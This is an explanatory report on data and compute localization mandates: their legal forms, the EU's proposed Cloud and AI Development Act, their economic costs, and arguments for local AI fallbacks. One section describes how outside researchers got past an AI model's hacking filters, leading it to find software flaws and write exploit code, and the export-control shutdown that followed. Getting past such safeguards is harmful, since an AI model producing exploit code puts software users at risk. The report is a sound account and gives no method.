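# Data and compute localization mandates: their economic costs and their effects on AI development and safety

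## What localization mandates require

A localization mandate is a legal rule that keeps data, or the computers that process data, inside a country or under that country's control. Most of the older mandates cover company accounts, payments, health records or personal data in general, and were not written with artificial intelligence in mind. They have become AI policy because AI depends on large stores of data and on data centers, both of which they regulate.

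### Why AI has a location

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train the model, developers feed it text, images or records, measure how far its output falls from what the data contain, adjust the weights to shrink the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times on thousands of specialized chips. They then copy the weights onto other machines and run the model to answer requests that users send over the network, a stage called inference. According to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), training a large language model takes high-performance computing, which a developer can rent from a cloud company, while running a finished model takes less and a small one can work on an ordinary computer. The processing power used in both stages is usually called "compute". The training data and the chips are kept in buildings,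 each of which draws on one power grid and falls under one country's law. A hospital in Lyon that sends a patient's notes to a model running in Virginia has therefore exported the notes.

A data center's location matters because of territorial jurisdiction, a state's legal power over what happens on its soil. But states also have legal power over their own companies abroad. An American cloud company with servers in Frankfurt is therefore subject to both German and American law, and a rule that only requires the servers to be in Germany doesn't remove American jurisdiction over the company. The largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

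### A ladder of mandates

A data localization mandate requires that certain data stay in a country for storage or processing, with or without a ban on sending them abroad as well. The demands vary a great deal. From mildest to most severe, with one law for each:

1. **Keep a copy at home.** India's company accounting rules let a firm keep its electronic books on a foreign server so long as a backup, refreshed daily, sits on a server in India.
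2. **Store at home, transfers allowed.** Russia's Federal Law 242-FZ, in force since September 2015, requires companies to hold Russian citizens' personal data in databases in Russia. They may then send copies abroad, subject to separate rules on transfers.
3. **Process at home.** Turkey's payments law of 2013 requires payment companies to keep their information systems in the country, backups included, so that the computing happens there along with the record-keeping.
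4. **No transfers.** Australia's My Health Records Act of 2012 forbids the operators of the national health record system to hold or process identifiable patient records outside Australia.
5. **Local ownership and staff.** A French law of May 2024 tells state bodies that put especially sensitive data in a commercial cloud to pick one that shields the data from foreign governments. SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's certificate for such services, caps any single non-European shareholder at 24 percent and all of them together at 39, and requires the provider to administer the service from within the EU.

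A localization rule's economic burden depends on its scope as well as its strictness. Australia's strict ban covers only one health system, while Russia's milder rule applies to nearly every company with Russian customers.

For an AI developer, a ban on records leaving the country is much more demanding than a requirement to keep a copy there, which takes only some disk space. If records may not leave, training on them and answering questions about them must also happen in the country, so somebody has to install suitable chips there. A strict data mandate thus works as a compute localization mandate, which is a rule that AI or cloud computing for certain uses run on machines inside a country, or on machines that its own firms own and operate. It also limits which models can be used with the data. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published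 its weights, and run it in a local data center. The owners of most frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of the day) don't release the weights, so a customer can use such a model on these records only if its owner chooses to run it in the country.

Governments often present these rules as part of "sovereign AI", meaning a state's effort to control the data, computing, models or rules on which its AI depends. The term has no legal meaning. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found that people apply it to national language models, chip factories and data localization. Some people use it to mean self-sufficiency, which Meinhardt and colleagues call practically impossible, while others mean only more control over parts of the supply chain. A country can pursue sovereign AI through subsidies and purchases without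 imposing a mandate.

### Transfer restrictions, and why they need a separate name

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is a transfer restriction rather than a localization mandate. It sets conditions on sending personal data abroad but does not require companies to store the data in Europe. Under Articles 44 to 49, a company may export personal data if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, if the company binds the recipient through standard contract clauses or a similar device, or in narrower cases such as explicit consent. For example, a shop in Madrid that meets one of these conditions can keep its customer files in Ohio.

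In practice, a company may keep data at home even when no law requires it, if the paperwork for sending the data abroad becomes heavy enough. In 2020, in Schrems II, the EU's highest court struck down the arrangement that had covered most transfers to the United States and told exporters to examine the surveillance laws of the receiving country. The Belgian law firm Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that localization concerns have become more prominent since that judgment.

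Much of the evidence cited about localization concerns transfer restrictions, which researchers study because they are numerous, have clear adoption dates, and are similar enough across countries to compare. Applying a finding about the GDPR to a localization mandate is therefore an extrapolation, and it could overstate or understate the mandate's effect. A mandate leaves firms less choice, so its effect on the data it covers should be larger, but it often covers far less data. OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) models transfer rules and localization rules as separate scenarios, using a general equilibrium model, which simulates many linked markets to estimate how a policy changes trade and national output. Within localization, it also separates storage requirements that leave data free to travel from those that also ban transfers.

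Economists at the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies, have arranged transfer rules on a seven-step scale. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, used it to grade the general privacy laws of 158 countries, with these results among others:

| Level | What a company must do to send personal data abroad | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; no rule exists | United States, Afghanistan |
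| 1 | Send freely, but answer for any later misuse | Canada, Hong Kong, India |
| 2 | Judge for itself whether the destination is safe, or rely on consent, contract or necessity | Australia, South Africa, Mexico |
| 3 | Send to destinations that a public authority has approved; elsewhere use standard contracts, binding company rules or consent | Japan, Nigeria |
| 4 | As at level 3, and ensure that the home country's rules follow the data, with liability for what happens downstream | European Union, United Kingdom |
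| 5 | Send freely to approved destinations; get the regulator's permission for each transfer elsewhere | Russia, Saudi Arabia |
| 6 | Get the regulator's permission for every transfer | China, Egypt |

By the end of 2024, 71 of the 158 countries stood at level 4 or above. Kässi and Lehdonvirta had a large language model read the laws and assign the levels. A human reviewer agreed with the model on all 20 of a random sample, but when the researchers reworded the instructions, the two most divergent versions agreed only 86 percent of the time on whether a law reached level 4. The scale measures the law on the books and ignores enforcement. It also leaves out rules for single sectors, which include many localization mandates. Australia is at level 2 despite its ban on exporting health records, and India is at level 1 although its central bank has required since 2018 that payment data be stored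 only in India. The grading is also coarse at the top of the scale, where China sits even though it has let most companies export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without any filing since March 2024. The scale is therefore a fair guide to how hard a country makes it to export personal data in general, but a poor one to whether it has localization mandates.

Localization mandates are much rarer than laws that restrict or complicate data transfers. The best count comes from the OECD economists Chiara Del Giovane, Janos Ferencz and Javier López González. In 2023 they found 100 localization measures in 40 countries, and more than two thirds of these combined a storage requirement with a ban on transfers. Over half dated from the preceding decade. By comparison, Kässi and Lehdonvirta cite a tally of 172 countries and autonomous regions that had some law restricting or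 complicating the transfer of personal data by 2024. The OECD and WTO report that localization measures kept increasing up to 2024, despite trade agreements that limit them. These totals call for some caution, because one country may put in a single statute what another spreads over five.

### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026 after a public consultation in 2025, is the most elaborate attempt so far to write rules for computing rather than data. It responds to the concentration of the European cloud market. Three non-European hyperscalers control over 70 percent of that market, and the share of EU providers fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. The proposal would speed up permits for data centers and aims to triple Europe's capacity in five to seven years. The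 part that resembles a mandate covers what governments may buy. The Commission based this part on experience with less strict requirements, writing that data localization "proved to only partially solve" the problem of foreign control.

The proposal therefore creates four assurance levels for cloud services, based on how well each service is protected from foreign control. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria.

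Level 1 mostly concerns location. The provider needs a legal establishment in the EU and must keep its machines and its customers' data, including usage logs, there unless the public buyer explicitly asks otherwise. Technical support may come from abroad under safeguards. Foreign-owned providers are eligible, so an American hyperscaler's Irish subsidiary could qualify. However, a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has imposed such a requirement since 2021. Providers assess their own compliance at this level.

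At level 2 the staff must work in the EU too, and data from the service may not be used to train any AI system that a foreign company operates. A provider with a foreign parent can still pass if it shows that neither the parent nor the parent's government can read customer data, degrade the service or impose foreign sanctions through it. The provider must pay an independent auditor to check all this and review it every year. It is unclear whether an American company could pass such an audit. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, and Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an implicit admission that technical controls do not put the companies beyond the reach of American law.

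Foreign control alone disqualifies a provider from level 3, and the provider's staff must be EU citizens. The Commission may make an exception for providers from a particular country if, among other conditions, the EU has approved that country's privacy law, the country has no power to make a provider cut off service, and it opens its own public contracts to European clouds. Level 4 allows no exception and also bars foreign entities from controlling the design or maintenance of the software. That requirement is hard to meet because the industry runs largely on American code.

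The criteria don't cover hardware at any level. A level 4 cloud could run on chips from Nvidia, a US company, and for AI work it probably would. It is less clear whether the criteria cover AI models. The levels apply to cloud services, and a ministry that rents a model over the network seems to be buying a cloud service. But the annex borrows a definition of software that refers to computer code, and a model's weights are not obviously code.

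### Whom the Act would bind

Under the proposal, the levels would bind public buyers, and would affect private companies only if they want to sell to those buyers. EU institutions and national, regional and local authorities that buy cloud services for their own exclusive use would need at least level 1, whatever the size of the contract. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, and every two years after that, each member state would have to identify the public activities that matter to public order, in fields such as defense, policing, justice, energy and health, and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule an assignment it found too lax. An authority whose cloud service did not meet the required level would have up to 12 months to move to one that did.

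In exceptional cases, a buyer may disregard the levels, giving reasons, if no recognized service can do the job, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would bring disproportionate cost. The law firm Eubelius notes that the text does not define "disproportionate", whereas a sister proposal, the Industrial Accelerator Act, presumes a cost is disproportionate once the price difference exceeds 25 percent. This gives buyers considerable discretion, and the firm expects competitors to challenge those who use it. The procurement rules do not apply to state-owned companies in the utilities sector.

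Under a second, weaker instrument, authorities buying AI systems or innovative cloud services must give bidders some credit for European technology and hardware. This credit may not decide the award. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Global Tech, notes a suggested ceiling of 15 points out of 120.

A bank, a carmaker or an AI startup could still use any cloud it liked. Under the proposal, private operators of critical infrastructure "may" carry out a similar risk assessment, and the Commission could later make assessments and protective measures compulsory for some of them. According to Eubelius, the Commission also hopes that level 1 will become the market standard for private customers. As proposed, the Act's legal requirements apply to public procurement, so estimates for an economy-wide mandate would overstate its effects.

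None of this is law yet. A briefing from the European Parliament's research service, last updated on 18 November 2026, lists the Act as legislation in progress. Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, according to the official procedure file, European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the big telecom operators' association likes the general direction of Parliament's draft report but warns against extending mandatory requirements to private critical operators, so the limit to public buyers may not survive the negotiations. If the two institutions agree, most of the Act would apply within a year of publication. The Act would allow a year for the risk assessments and up to another for migration, so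 if it passed in mid-2027, the last ministry might not move to a new cloud until mid-2029.

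## The case against mandates: duplicated costs and smaller markets

The economic objection to localization mandates starts with duplicated fixed costs. A data center's building, power connection, guards and lawyers cost much the same whether it serves one country or ten, so a company that can serve ten countries from one site can charge each customer less. A mandate removes that saving. Critics also cite other losses, such as idle chips and weaker fraud detection, and they don't accept that better privacy or security makes up for them.

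Much of the published case against mandates comes from organizations that take money from the industry mandates would hurt. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns against mandates, lists Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Nvidia, Anthropic and Visa among the donors who gave it more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year (ITIF, *Our Supporters*). *2025 Trade Barriers for Digital Exports* (2025), which counts mandates among the main threats to American digital sales, comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for technology companies. The Open Cloud Coalition, a group of cloud companies, commissioned *Breaking Barriers to Cloud Customer Choice* (Bauer, Dugo and Pandya, 2025) from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a free-trade think tank in Brussels.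 That commission did not cover the earlier localization work for which ECIPE is best known.

Researchers with different funders have reached similar conclusions. Medine wrote *Data Localization* (2024) for the Center for Global Development, a think tank concerned with poverty, with support from the Hewlett Foundation, a charity. The British government paid for Frontier Economics' *The Extent and Impact of Data Localisation* (2022).

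### Paying for the same thing several times

Suppose, hypothetically, that a data center costs $12 million a year to run, however many people use it, and a company has 1 million users in each of six countries. If one site may serve all six, the cost is $2 per user. If every country requires its own site, the company spends $72 million, or $12 per user. A smaller rival with 100,000 users in each country sees its cost per user rise from $20 to $120. The gap between the two firms in cost per user grows from $18 to $108.

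The rival's cost per user is ten times the large company's both before and after the mandates, so the harm depends on how much users will pay. At $30 per user a year, both firms can cover their costs with a shared site, but only the large company can do so under six mandates.

The example is exaggerated because it treats the whole $12 million as fixed. A firm with a tenth of the users needs far fewer chips, and it can rent space in someone else's data center if the country has a suitable one. But AI still has a high minimum cost, because a large model takes up at least one expensive server however few requests it answers.

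OECD's *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures* (2023) draws on interviews with 11 companies, most with headquarters in G7 countries, about which costs are duplicated in practice. Payment companies said that server space for a local copy is fairly cheap, and that the main expense is duplicating the security equipment and staff needed to protect it. Medine adds that a company under a keep-a-copy rule may pay twice, once for the foreign cloud it already uses and again for the local servers.

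The OECD economists also drew on a 2022 survey of 85 businesses in 32 countries. On average, these firms expected a local storage rule to raise their data management costs by 16 percent, and a storage rule with a ban on transfers to raise them by 55 percent. The second figure depends heavily on the 8 percent of respondents, or about seven firms, that said a ban would stop them operating internationally. The economists had to choose an arbitrary value for these exits and counted each as a 500 percent increase, which accounts for roughly 40 of the 55 points. The remaining firms expected an average increase of something like 16 percent.

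A mandate may also force a company to build a data center in an expensive place. Bauer, Ferracane and colleagues (2016) found in *Unleashing Internal Data Flows in the EU* that running one cost twice as much in the most expensive member state as in the cheapest.

### Chips that stand idle

People mostly use AI in the daytime, so a national data center with enough chips for a busy afternoon has many of them idle at four in the morning. A company with sites in several time zones can use idle chips at one site to meet demand at another. This works better for AI than for older internet services. A server produces an ordinary web page in tens of milliseconds, and sending the request to another continent can add up to 200 milliseconds, making the wait much longer. An AI answer often takes seconds, so the same delay adds proportionally little.

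Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *SkyLB*, used records of real chatbot conversations to estimate the saving from sharing computing across regions. Over a day, the load varied by a factor of 2.9 to 32.6 in single regions, but by a factor of only 1.3 when five regions were combined. A company that bought enough computing for the combined peak would spend 40.5 percent less than one that bought enough for each region's own peak. The researchers then built a system that forwards requests between regions and tested it with three times as many users in the United States as in Asia or Europe. Nine copies of the model did the work that took twelve when each region handled only its own requests, a saving of 25 percent.

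The lower figure is safer to use because the higher one assumes that regions share their capacity perfectly. Both figures come from pooling demand across continents. An EU-wide mandate would still let a company pool demand between Lisbon and Helsinki, but their time zones are only two hours apart, so their peaks largely coincide. The loss is also smaller for a company with work that can wait until night, such as training runs.

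Pooling also slows responses. *WANSpec* (2026) reports more than 900,000 measurements, collected over three days by sending requests from seven Amazon cloud regions to AI services in six. In London, answers started later during the daytime, most likely because the chips were busy. But even at the daily peak, a local answer started sooner than a typical answer from another continent.

Cloud companies already sell this kind of pooling. According to *HACO* (2026), Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out AI models, lets customers either send their requests anywhere in the world or keep them within one geographic area. A customer under a national mandate generally has to give up the worldwide option. *SageServe* (2025), a study based on Microsoft's AI workloads, models pooling only between American data centers, "to avoid issues of data sovereignty".

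### Fewer sellers, dearer inputs

Some suppliers will not pay the extra cost. Cloud companies told the OECD economists that, under a strict mandate, they would serve only countries where they already had data centers or could profitably build them. Payment companies said that in large markets they would absorb the cost, offer fewer services or raise prices, but that they might leave small ones. On this account, a mandate would do more harm in a smaller market such as Kenya than in a larger one such as India.

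The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would narrow the choice of suppliers more directly. CCIA warned in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) that the Act would divide Europe "in 27 different ways", because each member state would decide which public activities need which assurance level. It asked for technical security tests in place of rules about a company's origin. Its complaint that no international provider could meet the requirements is too broad, since level 1 is open to foreign-owned companies. But the Commission's own assessment, quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, largely supports the complaint for levels 3 and 4. Few European suppliers may qualify either. Lauwereys reported in *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on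 US tech* (2026) that CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, warned that most independent providers can't meet the Act's conditions.

Higher computing prices then raise costs for every firm that uses data. This effect is central to *The Costs of Data Localisation*, an ECIPE study of seven jurisdictions by van der Marel, Lee-Makiyama and Bauer. In *A Friendly Fire on Economic Recovery*, they explain that their method relates the strictness of a country's data rules to productivity in the industries that buy data services. Cory (2017) summarizes such studies in *Cross-Border Data Flows*, a report for ITIF, and puts the national losses they report at 0.7 to 1.7 percent of GDP.

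Frontier Economics calls localization a tax on a country's own exports. A manufacturer that pays more for computing has to charge more abroad or earn less, and in Frontier's model a country's own rules usually reduce its exports more than its trading partners' rules do. Higher costs also deter newcomers, which gives established firms a reason to settle for the sheltered home market.

Medine is more concerned with the poor. His example is TymeBank, a South African bank that runs on cloud computing and has 8.3 million customers. It spends about $4 to sign up a customer at a kiosk and 60 cents online. With sums this small, a modest rise in computing costs could make the poorest customers unprofitable. Medine doesn't measure this effect, so it remains a plausible inference from one bank's costs.

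### Data that is worth more together

Banks train fraud detection models on past payments. If criminals try a new trick in Brazil in March and in Poland in April, a model trained on the Brazilian payments may catch the Polish fraud. A transfer ban would keep the Brazilian payments out of the training data. The OECD report cites a finance industry estimate that such bans could cause a 50 percent loss in fraud modeling, but it doesn't make clear what would fall by half. Cory makes the same argument for medicine, where pooling data matters most for rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in a million has about ten patients in Portugal, too few to learn much from. Medine extends the argument to AI in general, saying that a country that keeps its data at home may get models that fit its people poorly, and that if many countries do so, the models get worse for everyone.

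The Institute of International Finance (IIF 2020), which represents large financial firms, attributes part of the appeal of mandates to the slogan that data is the new oil. Unlike oil, data can be exported as a copy while the country keeps the original. But only rules that ban transfers cause the loss that comes from keeping data separate. A rule that merely requires a copy to stay in the country still allows the data to be combined elsewhere.

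### Does local storage protect data?

Governments more often defend mandates on privacy and security grounds. They want to protect data from hackers and foreign spies and ensure that their own courts and police can access it.

Critics reply that a company can't escape a country's law by moving its files. Cory argues that a bank with branches in a country has to obey that country's privacy rules wherever it keeps its records. He concedes an exception for a small foreign website with no presence in the country, but a storage rule is as hard to enforce against that website as a privacy law is.

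Cory and Dascoli (2021) argue in *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally, What They Cost* that protection from hackers depends on encryption, access controls and trained staff, and that a secure server in Malaysia is no different from one in Britain. They point out that one of the most notorious thefts of American government data hit servers on the government's own premises. Large cloud companies can also afford better security than most of their customers. A mandate can weaken defenses if it stops firms in different countries from comparing records of attacks.

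These arguments are persuasive about hackers, but encryption works better for storage than for AI. A customer who encrypts its records before uploading them, and keeps the key, can store them almost anywhere. But a machine normally has to decrypt the records before it can run a model on them, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to read them.

The reply also works less well against foreign governments. Medine cites a law firm's study of government powers over cloud companies. In every country examined, the government could order a cloud company to disclose customer data in some situations, and in most cases the order could reach data abroad if the company did business in the country. Critics take this as proof that local storage doesn't keep foreign governments out. They are right about foreign-owned clouds, but the same fact supports rules about who owns the servers. According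 to CER's *Should the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Make Europe Richer or Safer?* (2026), the European Commission justifies its ownership requirements as the only way to sufficiently reduce the risk of foreign snooping or of a "kill switch" that could be used from abroad to shut the service down.

Some people have more to fear from their own government. Medine recounts a *Washington Post* report that Vietnamese officials privately told Meta it would have to store data in the country only if it broke their content laws. Meta responded by tightening its controls on what users could post. A Vietnamese dissident's data is probably more private on a server abroad.

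Critics also warn that keeping all copies in one country creates a single point of failure. On 1 March 2026, Iranian strikes hit three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages in banking and payments. Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that one can take over from another, but the strikes impaired two of the three Emirati zones at once (Abuwasel, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*). Under data residency rules, customers must either keep everything local and risk losing it in an attack or back it up abroad and risk breaking the law (TeleGeography, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Ukraine faced that choice in March 2022, just after introducing a law that kept state registers on servers in the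 country. Within the month, with the Russian invasion under way, the cabinet allowed copies abroad.

Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that a fire at a South Korean government data center in September 2025 destroyed 96 systems, none of which had a backup server ready to take over. The fire is weaker evidence against mandates because backup servers at a second site elsewhere in South Korea would have been enough.

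Sometimes only the local copy remains accessible. Landlocked Rwanda has relied on data cables through Uganda and Tanzania, and if somebody cut them, it could lose access to anything it stored overseas. This is the reverse of the Gulf case, though Medine thinks it unlikely. A rule that only requires a local copy lets a company guard against both dangers by keeping a second copy abroad, which a transfer ban forbids.

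### Dependence on open foreign supply

The economic case compares mandates with a world in which foreign computing is cheap and available. In the invented example, the shared site costs $2 per user, but its owner could charge almost $12 before any of the six countries would save money by building its own. How much of the $10 saving reaches users therefore depends on how hard sellers compete, and in Europe three hyperscalers dominate the market.

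Availability matters even more than price. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, wants Europe to build more data centers but warns it against "withdrawal from the only frontier-compute stack that currently exists", meaning the American-led supply of chips, clouds and models. If that is the only supply, leaving it would be very expensive, but Europe would also have no alternative if the US government restricted access. The five countries without a site get the $2 price only as long as the sixth lets the service run, and a new data center can take years to build.

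## The case for mandates: dependence, bargaining power and local industry

Supporters of mandates doubt that foreign computing will always be available. The European Commission, politicians in Canada and many European cloud companies make this argument. Supporters also want to keep data out of reach of foreign legal orders, earn more from it at home, and give domestic suppliers time to grow. Some supporters and some critics have a financial interest in whether mandates are adopted.

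*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan 2026) reports that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80 percent of its technology, and that the United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said of the technologies that keep hospitals and power grids running, "We cannot afford to depend on others." On 12 June 2026, nine days after the Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act, the US government cut off foreign access to two of the world's most capable AI models.

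### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

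On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China or Russia could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. As a further reason, officials claimed in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos through Fable, and that Anthropic had brushed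 off their warnings. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given the company 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and no details of the problem.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the flaws were minor, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find. The company later tested several of those models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they found the same flaws. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Most of the public evidence on how serious the bypass was comes from Anthropic, so outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute.

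The order's legal basis was also uncertain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), by a law professor, explains that export controls on AI had until then dealt almost entirely with chips. A customer who uses a model over the network never receives its weights, so it is far from clear that such use counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, presumably because it thought existing law fell short. Despite these doubts, foreign customers lost access within hours.

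The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell officials about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

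The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, agreed that the new models raised serious security concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). European politicians were blunter. Nolan quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Nolan also reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, believes others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

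Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said of the U.S. restrictions that "nobody has done anything wrong," but that Canada would be doing so if it failed to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He had launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy eight days before the order, and it included computing under Canadian control (The Next Web, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

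Businesses seem to have been less alarmed than politicians. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes the researcher Francesca Musiani as saying that most European companies still put AI adoption and performance ahead of sovereignty. Supporters give this as one reason for a mandate, because each company pays the full cost of a backup while much of the harm from a failed hospital or payment system falls on other people.

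### What a fallback is worth

A country that pays for local capacity is buying insurance against a cut-off. Suppose, hypothetically, that the capacity costs an extra $1 billion a year, a serious cut-off would cost the country $20 billion, and the capacity would avert half of that loss. The expected saving each year is $10 billion multiplied by the chance of a cut-off that year, so the capacity is worth buying if that chance is above 10 percent, or more than one cut-off a decade on average.

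The result depends heavily on how much of the loss the capacity averts. If it averts a tenth instead of half, the chance of a cut-off would have to exceed 50 percent a year for the insurance to be worth its cost.

Running Fable 5 on local servers would not have kept it available in June. Amazon, which also offers Anthropic's models through its cloud, posted a notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". A ministry that had insisted on a data center in Frankfurt would have lost the model at the same time as users in the United States. European ownership of the data center wouldn't have helped either, because Anthropic would still have had to obey the order. The French computing company Bull, which sells alternatives, also argues in *When a government you don't answer to can switch off your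 AI* that keeping data in a local region does nothing to secure access to the model.

Once a company has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on European-owned servers, no foreign government can turn it off. Melious, a company that sells this service, makes this point in *The Fable 5 shutdown and who holds the off-switch*, but admits that it has nothing to match the frontier models. A domestic developer such as France's Mistral could also supply a model that the US government can't withdraw, though Nolan notes that Mistral's models lag behind the American ones. How much of the loss either option would avert depends on the task. A somewhat weaker model may summarize letters well enough but be of little use for finding software flaws.

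The fallback also needs chips. An open-weight model is easy to download, but a country whose hospitals all switch to it at once needs enough machines to run it. This is the best argument for spending on local computing as well as on models. Chips already installed would keep working during a cut-off, even if the US government also blocked sales of new ones.

The June cut-off is better evidence that an interruption can happen than that one would cost $20 billion. Few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been out, and they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or buy from another American company. Suppose an interruption like this cost a country $500 million and happened every year. If local capacity averted half of that loss, it would save $250 million a year, a quarter of its yearly cost. The other $750 million would have to come from protection against something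 much worse, such as the loss of all American models and clouds for months. The chance of such a loss would still have to exceed 7.5 percent a year for the capacity to be worth its cost.

Small interruptions seem likely to recur. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June controls helped create a licensing system that is voluntary only in name. But nobody has a good estimate of the chance of a large and lasting cut-off. A cautious government might reasonably buy the insurance even below the break-even point, as homeowners do against fire, because it could not easily recover if hospitals, banks and power grids all failed together. The calculation supports having the capacity,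 but a government could also get it without a mandate, by renting machines itself.

### Bargaining with a partial fallback

Supporters argue that even a partial fallback improves a country's bargaining position, in reply to the common objection that a second-rate one isn't worth having. Carney made the point simply: "It is never a good idea to have one option." In the invented example, a country with no fallback would lose $20 billion in a cut-off, so it would do better to accept any demand that costs it less than that. With a fallback that halves the loss, it would refuse any demand costing more than $10 billion. A foreign government that understands this has less to gain from making the threat. The fallback therefore has some value even if no cut-off ever comes, which the insurance calculation leaves out.

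Dependence already seems to affect policy. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who founded the EuroStack Industry Initiative to promote European technology, called the Commission's June proposals "very feeble" and argued that the Commission had weakened its rules on buying European under pressure from Washington. If she is right, the United States got a concession without cutting anything off. American officials also have to worry about losing customers. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry as a whole. That worry is more serious if foreign customers have another supplier.

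The June order is a poor example of bargaining, though, because the US government asked Anthropic for security fixes and demanded nothing of Europe or Canada. A better fallback might at most have helped European and Canadian organizations regain access to Mythos 5 sooner. A mandate that shuts out American companies could also provoke tariffs, which would use up some of the bargaining power it was meant to create.

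### Foreign legal orders and the CLOUD Act

A foreign government can also demand data. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails that it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant did not apply in Ireland, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled it in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. The law requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it stores them.

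Under the Act, officials still need a warrant or another legal order to obtain data from foreign servers, and a provider can ask a court to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law. But the Act's own procedure for such challenges applies only where that country has signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have.

The risk to European customers of American clouds is therefore real but hard to estimate. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that this had never happened. The European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026) examines the risks from such foreign laws.

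A CLOUD Act order binds an American company wherever its servers are, just as the June order did. Rules about who owns and runs the servers offer more protection than rules about their location, but a European cloud company with a large business in the United States may still fall under American jurisdiction.

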